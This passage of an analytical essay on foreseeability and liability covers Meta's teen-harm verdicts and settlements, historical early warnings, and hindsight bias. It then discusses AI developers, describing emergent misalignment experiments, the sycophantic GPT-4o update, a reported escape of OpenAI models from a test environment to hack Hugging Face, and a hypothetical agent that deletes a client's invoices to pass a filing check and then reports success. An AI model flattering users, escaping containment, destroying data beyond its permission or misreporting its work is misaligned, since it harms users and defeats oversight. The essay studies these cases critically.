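On March 24, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled New Mexicans about the safety of its platforms. The jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

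Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal claim usually aimed at things like polluted rivers. He compared the platforms to a factory, with psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. Meta had found in its own 2019 tests that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults acting inappropriately toward children, belonged to teenagers.

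Biedscheid relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, to assess causation. Ward analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and the medical literature, and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

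Judges normally decide civil cases this way, and they do not need scientific certainty to do so. But Ward's numbers are less precise than they look. Although he adjusted for other influences that the survey measured, a single year's survey cannot show whether the depression or the heavy use came first. His estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's. The evidence that Meta knew of a risk to teenagers is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of injured children.

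Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, he also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and required warnings. But he declined to order changes to the ranking algorithms, endless scrolling or autoplay. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reasoning that changing such features could put Meta at an unreasonable competitive disadvantage and might violate Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech. He thought lawmakers or regulators should deal with them across the industry.

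Meta said it would appeal. It argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, that New Mexico had ignored other apps, and that many of the changes the state wanted were impossible (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

### The states' settlement and the trials that followed

A larger case, which 29 states brought in 2023, went to trial in Oakland on August 18. Meta denied intentionally trying to addict children (The Straits Times, *Meta rejects allegations it sought to hook children as landmark trial begins*, 2026). It settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg testified.

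Under the main agreement, Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The main agreement still needed a judge's approval when JURIST published *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. New Mexico and Florida are not on Meta's (2026) list of participants.

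Meta will pay about 30 percent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and pay matching amounts. DuPont argued in the 1980s that it could do little about CFCs alone, and Meta similarly argues that it can do little alone because teenagers can move to another app. Unlike DuPont in those years, Meta has agreed to some restrictions without waiting for its rivals.

Under a settlement with Meta, teenagers in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personalized ranking, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

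*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who object that the deal relies heavily on parents and leaves endless scrolling in place. The personalized feed also remains unless a teenager or parent changes it. About $12 billion of the $17 billion settlement is guaranteed. Even the full amount is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives as $201 billion.

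Meta lost again in New Mexico in September, when a jury in a separate case found that it had willfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The verdict did not address whether Meta's feed had spread hatred.

Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continued after the states' settlement. A second Los Angeles trial was due to begin in the fall, over the depression, anxiety and eating disorders of two teenagers from Illinois and Mississippi. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection. TikTok and YouTube also settled, leaving only Snap, which was finalizing an agreement on November 2, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).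 The terms are confidential, so they don't show what the companies expected a jury to conclude about their knowledge of the risk.

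## Early warnings, false alarms and hindsight

The cases so far suggest that societies blame makers more for what they do after the first warning than for failing to foresee the harm. The table tests this on all eight technologies. A warning counts if it was credible and reached the maker or the scientific literature. An action counts as effective if it substantially reduced people's exposure to the danger.

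| Technology | First warning | First effective action | Years between | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922: scientists write to General Motors | 1973: US limits on lead | 51 | Almost no liability |
| Comet | 1953: regulator proposes fatigue tests for cabins | 1954: grounding | 1 | Inquiry found no negligence |
| Thalidomide | 1959: reports of nerve damage | 1961: withdrawal | 2 | Trial ended without a verdict; company paid a settlement |
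| Asbestos | 1898: British factory inspector's report | 1931: British rules on factory dust | 33 | Courts held many companies liable |
| CFCs | 1974: theory of ozone loss | 1978: US ban on most CFC spray cans | 4 | No significant liability |
| Therac-25 | 1985: first overdose | 1987: halt to routine treatment, then repairs | 2 | Settlements, no ruling on fault |
| 737 MAX | 2012: slow response in a simulator | 2019: grounding | 7 | Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA and compensated families; judge dismissed the charge |
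| Social media (harm to teenagers) | 2018: Meta's internal research | 2026: settlement limiting teenagers' use | 8 | Juries found against Meta and YouTube; appeals pending |

Several of these dates are debatable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) starts the history of asbestos in 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was harmful, and ends it in 1998, when the British government decided to ban white asbestos, a gap of a century. For the 737 MAX, the gap is less than five months, rather than seven years, if one starts with the first crash.

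The idea fits the thalidomide case best. The court in Aachen excused Grünenthal's testing before 1957 but condemned how the company acted after doctors began to complain. The idea also fits the Los Angeles social media verdict, in which the jury found malice, oppression or fraud as well as negligence.

In asbestos cases, English judges excused companies for exposures that happened before the companies should have known about the danger. American judges blamed manufacturers for not knowing, and New Jersey made them pay even when they could not have known.

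The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX are awkward cases, because critics object to the original designs at least as much as to what the companies did later. The criminal charge against Boeing was about what two employees told the FAA before either crash.

The Comet and CFCs don't fit well with the pattern of blame falling on people who had been warned. The Comet inquiry excused de Havilland for both its design and its decisions after the warnings. Much of the popular blame for CFCs has fallen on Thomas Midgley, who had no warning, rather than on the executives who were warned in 1974.

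Leaded gasoline is the hardest case for the idea that blame depends on whether makers were warned. Its makers had warnings before the first sale, yet they paid almost nothing for the harm. The idea may still describe moral blame, since historians judge them severely. But it does not predict who will pay, because that also depends on whether victims can trace their injuries to a product.

### The *Late lessons* reports

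The European Environment Agency, which supplies information to EU policymakers, has studied such delays more systematically. Its 2001 report covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, benzene and mad cow disease. The agency asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what this cost, and what lessons followed. Many contributors had taken part in the events, including Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole and wrote the chapter on CFCs. These contributors knew their subjects well but were hardly neutral, as the editors pointed out.

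The European Environment Agency chapter *Twelve late lessons*, which draws the cases together, found that effective action often came years or decades after the problem was known. In many cases the information already existed, but it did not reach the right officials in time or they discounted it. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 but did not start research on whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. That research eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, although nobody had looked for any.

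The editors accept that CFC makers could not have known about ozone loss before 1974. But they argue that the makers had other warning signs from the start, because the gases were artificial, long-lasting and certain to spread everywhere, so any problem would take many years to go away. Such signs are a good reason to monitor a new chemical closely, but a weaker reason to blame anyone for selling it, because nobody could have said what harm to look for.

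### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

All 14 hazards in the 2001 report turned out to be real. Critics object that such histories include only warnings that came true, and so will always seem to show that people should have listened. The agency had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none of their examples suitable.

A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded gasoline and tried to answer this objection. In its chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Four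 of the 88 cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
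| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized an earlier version of their review for labeling uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

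A larger problem is that a list of complaints about overregulation is not a representative sample of warnings. The MMR scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and the review excluded it only because regulators never acted on it. That exclusion makes sense in a study of overregulation, but a company deciding whether to believe a warning needs to know how often warnings in general are wrong, and the review can't be used to estimate that.

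### What it costs to act on every warning

Suppose 100 credible warnings arrive, each about a different product, and 10 are right. Each dangerous product will do $1 billion of harm unless its maker withdraws it, and a withdrawal costs $150 million. A $2 million test identifies all 10 dangerous products but also wrongly fails 10 safe ones.

| Policy | Cost of acting | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
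| Ignore every warning | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Withdraw all 100 products | $15 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
| Test all 100 and withdraw the 20 that fail | $3.2 billion | $0 | $3.2 billion |

With these figures, withdrawing every product that draws a warning is worse than ignoring every warning. It becomes the better of the two policies only if each dangerous product does more than $1.5 billion of harm, ten times the cost of a withdrawal. Testing every product that draws a warning is much cheaper than either policy. A critic could fairly complain about 90 needless withdrawals but would have little reason to object to 90 needless tests, which would cost $180 million in total.

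Real tests are rarely this good. No short test would have revealed that light exposure to asbestos causes mesothelioma, and de Havilland's fatigue test gave false reassurance. Sometimes there is also no time to investigate before acting, as American health officials believed was the case in 1976.

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. According to some accounts, the officials who considered this thought distributing it would then take too long.

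About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the program because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put the total cost at roughly $225 million, including compensation and legal expenses.

The decision looks foolish now, but it was defensible then. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, $135 million was worth spending at any probability above about 3.5 percent. (The vaccine would have prevented only part of the loss, so the real threshold was higher.)

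### How hindsight changes judgment

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff measured how much more likely an event seems once people know it happened. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome, and each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred.

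The students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Across the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students also overestimated what others would have predicted without knowing the result.

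The outcome even changed which facts seemed relevant. Students read in the passage about the war that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who read that the British had won considered this fact much more important than those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence. In the study, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a city that could hire a drawbridge operator for the winter to prevent floods. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By Learned Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

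One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood, and 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. A second group heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57.7 percent found the city liable. In a third group, the judge warned participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but 56 percent still found the city liable.

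Each group had only about 25 people. They did not deliberate as a jury would, and they were not told that the plaintiff had to prove the case. A later study, *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, found that hindsight raised estimates of probability but did not affect judgments of negligence. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan, in *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice*, report evidence of hindsight bias in professional judges' assessments of negligence.

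Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a failed replication from 2024 that seems closely related to the Brazilian study. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size is less certain than the classic experiments suggest.

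An outcome can also be legitimate evidence about the earlier risk. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for handling it inconsistently. Suppose an engineer thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5 percent or 15 percent, which averages 10 percent. If a flood comes in the first winter, the engineer should raise the estimate to 12.5 percent. A juror may reasonably make the same adjustment, but the city could not have made it before the flood.

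Hindsight is most likely to bias jurors when they have to decide what a company should have known. Documents from before the accident are a better guide to what it knew, although lawyers choose which ones the jury sees. Strict liability avoids much of the problem when the jury does not have to decide what was foreseeable. This is another argument for Justice Pashman's rule on asbestos.

Histories of disasters, including the table of eight technologies, have the same weakness. Boeing's 2012 simulator result stands out because two aircraft later crashed. Judging it fairly requires knowing how many other worrying results Boeing had at the time and how many proved harmless. The 1959 letter about thalidomide is less affected by this weakness, because other doctors and pharmacists had been sending Grünenthal similar complaints for months.

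### How warnings become routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offers another explanation of why people inside an organization can miss what later looks obvious. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped from a booster rocket through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

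Engineers first found unexpected damage to a space shuttle O-ring after a flight in 1981. They investigated it and decided the joint still had enough safety margin, so flights continued. As more damage appeared and the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to accept damage that the original design had not allowed for. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them.

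In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and believed they were managing the risk properly. The same process may help explain why Therac-25 operators carried on through dozens of malfunctions a day, and it could explain how Boeing's staff repeated the simulator finding in six documents without changing the design. But it does not explain the asbestos executives' letters or Grünenthal's efforts to delay a paper on nerve damage, because in both cases people took the warnings seriously and tried to keep them from becoming public.

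One precaution is to write down in advance which results would stop a launch or a sale. Robert Kehoe and DuPont promised to act on proof of harm but never specified those results in advance.

### When a warning creates a duty to act

How strong the evidence for a warning must be depends on what people would have to do in response. A 1973 Swedish chemicals law, which the European Environment Agency cites as an example, let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk but required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt.

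Whether to act on a warning also depends on how much harm acting would do if the warning were wrong. In September 1854, the London doctor John Snow investigated a cholera outbreak and found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died in one neighborhood over several days had drunk from the same pump. Most experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread cholera, and Robert Koch didn't announce that he had found the germ until 30 years later. The authorities nevertheless removed the pump's handle the day after Snow recommended it. Snow is famous partly because he was right, but the decision would have been sensible even if he had been wrong, because people could get water elsewhere.

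A maker should at least investigate when someone with relevant expertise reports a pattern of injuries, or a mechanism for harm, that others can check. The 1959 letter about thalidomide and the 1974 theory of ozone loss both met that standard. A general worry that a new product might do unknown harm does not meet it, whether the product is a refrigerant or an AI model.

The duty to tell users and regulators should follow soon afterward, because it takes little effort and lets people protect themselves. Withdrawing a product usually requires stronger evidence, though weaker evidence can be enough if the possible harm is severe or people can easily do without the product. Grünenthal could have withdrawn its sleeping pill on evidence that would not have justified shutting down a blood supply.

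## AI developers and unexpected model behavior, 2022–2026

Since 2025, AI developers have had more specific evidence of unexpected model behavior, which is easier to act on than a general worry about unknown harm. Researchers retrained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then also praised Nazis. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot flatter users too much. Nine US states and dozens of private plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI over harm that they say it knew about or should have expected.

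A trained model's behavior is emergent when its developers neither specified nor expected it. This can happen because developers choose only part of how a model behaves.

### How developers train a model

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, usually in three stages:

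1. The model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make its predictions more accurate.
2. The developers train it further on good answers written by people or by other models. This is supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model writes its own answers, software scores them, and the numbers change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

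The score in the third stage combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of them: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developers choose the signals and how much each one counts.

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 3 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. The candid answer scores higher, 7.5 to 5.4, if quality has 90 percent of the weight, but lower, 5.5 to 7, if the two signals count equally. The flattering answer wins whenever user approval has more than a third of the weight, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

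Training also changes how the model answers questions that never came up in training. This makes the model useful, since no developer could write a reply to every possible question, but it also leads to unexpected behavior. A careful reviewer could have found the faulty instructions in the Therac-25's program, but there is no line of code that makes a chatbot flatter people for a reviewer to find.

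### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the replies did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the retrained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior had made the model misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

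OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect and called it surprising. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are harder to spot in training data.

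Reinforcement learning also made models broadly misaligned when the scoring software rewarded wrong answers. Models that instead learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27 to 35 percent of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that deception rose by 23 percentage points in a repeat of the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, but it also cites earlier work in which insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B.

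Critics doubt that these numbers mean much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the rate depends on who or what judges the answers, the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and the questions asked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that apparently minor features of the training data, such as reply length, can change the result. In *Position* (2026), models trained on odd but harmless preferences gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 5.9 percent of the time. That is about as often as in some experiments with insecure code, so part of the effect may come from unusual training in general rather than malicious data. These rates are well below 27 percent, but it is still concerning that harmless data can lead to misaligned answers.

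### Could anyone have predicted it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, but they argue that it was predictable. Before the harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the training examples and 822 test questions. They then used this activity to measure how far each question was from the center of the training examples. After training, the closest questions tended to get the worst answers. The correlation between a question's distance and how bad its answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking and 0 no relationship. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict its later behavior.

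This is good evidence that the behavior follows a pattern, but weaker evidence that anyone should have foreseen it in early 2025. The method ranks questions by how badly the model will answer them, which is useful to someone who already suspects that the training will cause problems. Li's team also reported the correlation for the layer of each model that gave the best result, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

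However, a developer did not need to predict the behavior to find it. Betley's main test consisted of eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. If a model misbehaves 27 percent of the time, asking for ten answers will expose the problem about 96 times in 100. This test costs almost nothing and is equivalent to the damp-chamber test for the imaginary floor adhesive.

A model can pass a test for misalignment and still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the usual test questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to answer in a coding template that resembled the insecure training data.

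| Model and share of insecure code in its training | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, coding template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

At a rate of 0.4 percent, even a test of 100 answers in the ordinary format would miss the problem about two times in three. The trigger can also look innocent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

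Findings also differ on how easy the problem is to fix. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment. Dubiński's team gave their models 10,000 good examples and still got misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. The results are compatible because Wang's team asked about subjects such as health, politics and boredom, in questions that did not resemble code. A developer who relied on those questions alone would be falsely reassured, as de Havilland was by its overloaded test section.

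All of these results come from laboratory experiments in which researchers used bad data on purpose, and nobody was hurt. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that real training data can contain some bad examples by accident, and in their experiments 5 percent was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The phenomenon was unforeseen in early 2025, and perhaps unforeseeable, but a developer would have difficulty claiming either now.

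### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an ordinary product update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

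OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's flattery of users by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). On May 2, OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

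The same account is unusually frank about what the company knew before the launch:

- The model did well on the standard tests of its abilities and behavior.
- A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of them specifically reported flattery.
- Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.
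- None of the tests that a model had to go through before launch measured it.

OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI did not foresee the harm but could have, because it knew about the general problem and could have tested for it. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI was relying on users' approval to detect a problem that the same approval had helped cause. John Downer had described a similar flaw in aircraft testing, where tests shared the mistakes of the design they were meant to check.

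In OpenAI's defense, it could hardly cancel every update that a few testers found slightly odd. It also withdrew this one within days of noticing the problem, whereas Grünenthal took more than two years to withdraw thalidomide. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even if users seemed happy with the model.

### Surprise or carelessness at Hugging Face

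In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had acted without human direction.

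Security experts criticized OpenAI. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI had acknowledged reducing the models' usual safeguards for the test. Jake Williams, another security specialist, strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing laboratory. Klonick, a law professor, agrees with them. She argues that OpenAI's apology sounded like an advertisement because it presented the company's own failure as proof of how powerful its models were.

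People who worry that advanced AI could threaten humanity saw the incident as a vindication because they had warned of something like it for years. Klonick concedes that they have a point. If researchers had been predicting the incident for years, it is harder for OpenAI to say that it was unforeseeable.

Klonick has the stronger argument about foreseeability. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and it had limited their internet access for safety. It would have had no reason to limit their access unless it thought they might cause trouble outside. The exact route may well have surprised the company, but an equally surprising explosion did not excuse the Post Office in the manhole case.

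It is less clear whether OpenAI was careless. The critics commented within days, relying largely on the company's own description, and Williams presented his view as a suspicion. An investigator would need to know what protections OpenAI had and whether a competent laboratory would have expected them to work.

### The private lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concern conversations with ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a Canadian mother's claim over the death of her daughter. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports the claim of a Californian with bipolar disorder, who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, and who blames a lack of safeguards. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died say ChatGPT gave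 her a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

California courts are handling many of the cases together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, expects three of its newest suits to join them. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed the product to keep people talking and that its safeguards were inadequate for children. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic.

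The group's director, Meetali Jain, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" exposing people to these risks. The suits also claim negligence, which could require showing only that the company should have known about them.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update could matter a great deal in these lawsuits. On May 2, 2025, the company wrote that this kind of behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. For conversations after that date, it can hardly claim that it had not thought of those risks. For earlier ones, the plaintiffs can cite its admission that staff had already discussed flattery, although OpenAI also said that it had not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The plaintiffs still have to show that the chatbot caused a particular death or illness, as plaintiffs did in the social media cases.

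The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI's reply, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, is a version of the old excuse. The company says that it could not have known what he was planning and that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. The widow has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

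The answer depends partly on what counts as the company's knowledge. If the gunman described his plan to ChatGPT, OpenAI's computers processed the description, but perhaps no employee saw it. Even if none did, the company could have foreseen that somebody would ask its chatbot for help with an attack, so much depends on how broadly the court defines the harm.

### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over similar concerns. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. All but Arizona's are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes. The eight states have the same lawyers, and long passages in their complaints are identical, so they are making essentially the same argument in eight courts.

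The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the alleged harms, which include encouraging suicide and violence, reinforcing delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The complaints also cover AI agents that act against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests such agents.

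The states say OpenAI should have known about the dangers because whistleblowers and others inside the company had pointed them out. They accuse it of hurrying from one model to the next without enough safety testing. They also say it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states call both the harm to teenagers and the harm from rogue agents foreseeable.

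The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which lets them focus on what OpenAI said about its products. Prosecutors took a similar approach with Boeing. A state might not have to show that the company foresaw a particular suicide if it can show that claims about safety testing were misleading. The strategy is sensible, but it could leave unresolved whether the product itself was defective.

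OpenAI replies that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. All the incidents in the complaints may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026. That timing would not excuse the harm, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. On rogue agents, OpenAI says it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident. It wants rules that apply to the whole AI industry, much as Meta wants its competitors to accept the same limits on teenagers' accounts.

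By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided what OpenAI knew or should have known in any of these cases. Courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims separately and may disagree.

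## Where the older cases fit trained AI systems and where they do not

Courts have barely begun to decide what AI developers should have known, so the older cases are the best guide to how judges might reason. A hypothetical incident can help show which lessons from those cases apply to trained AI systems.

A small accounting firm subscribes to an AI agent that can read, edit and delete files. An employee asks it to file a bakery's annual accounts by 5 p.m. The filing program rejects the accounts because 200 old invoices do not match the bank statements. At 4:40 the agent deletes the invoices and their backups. The program then accepts the accounts, and the agent reports that it has met the deadline. The bakery spends $40,000 rebuilding its records.

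Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The developer had tested it on thousands of office tasks, but deleting files would not have helped it finish any of them. The developer says no one could have known the agent would delete files.

### The duty to know and to test

American judges in asbestos and drug cases expected manufacturers to know what an expert would know and to test what they sold. This was fair because manufacturers could learn more about their products than their customers could, and tests could have revealed many of the dangers.

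The gap in knowledge between developers and users is at least as wide with AI, because developers know to expect surprising behavior and users may not. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people mistake a fluent model for something with human common sense, and so fail to predict what it will do. An accountant would hardly think to tell a colleague not to destroy a client's invoices, and may not think to tell an AI agent either.

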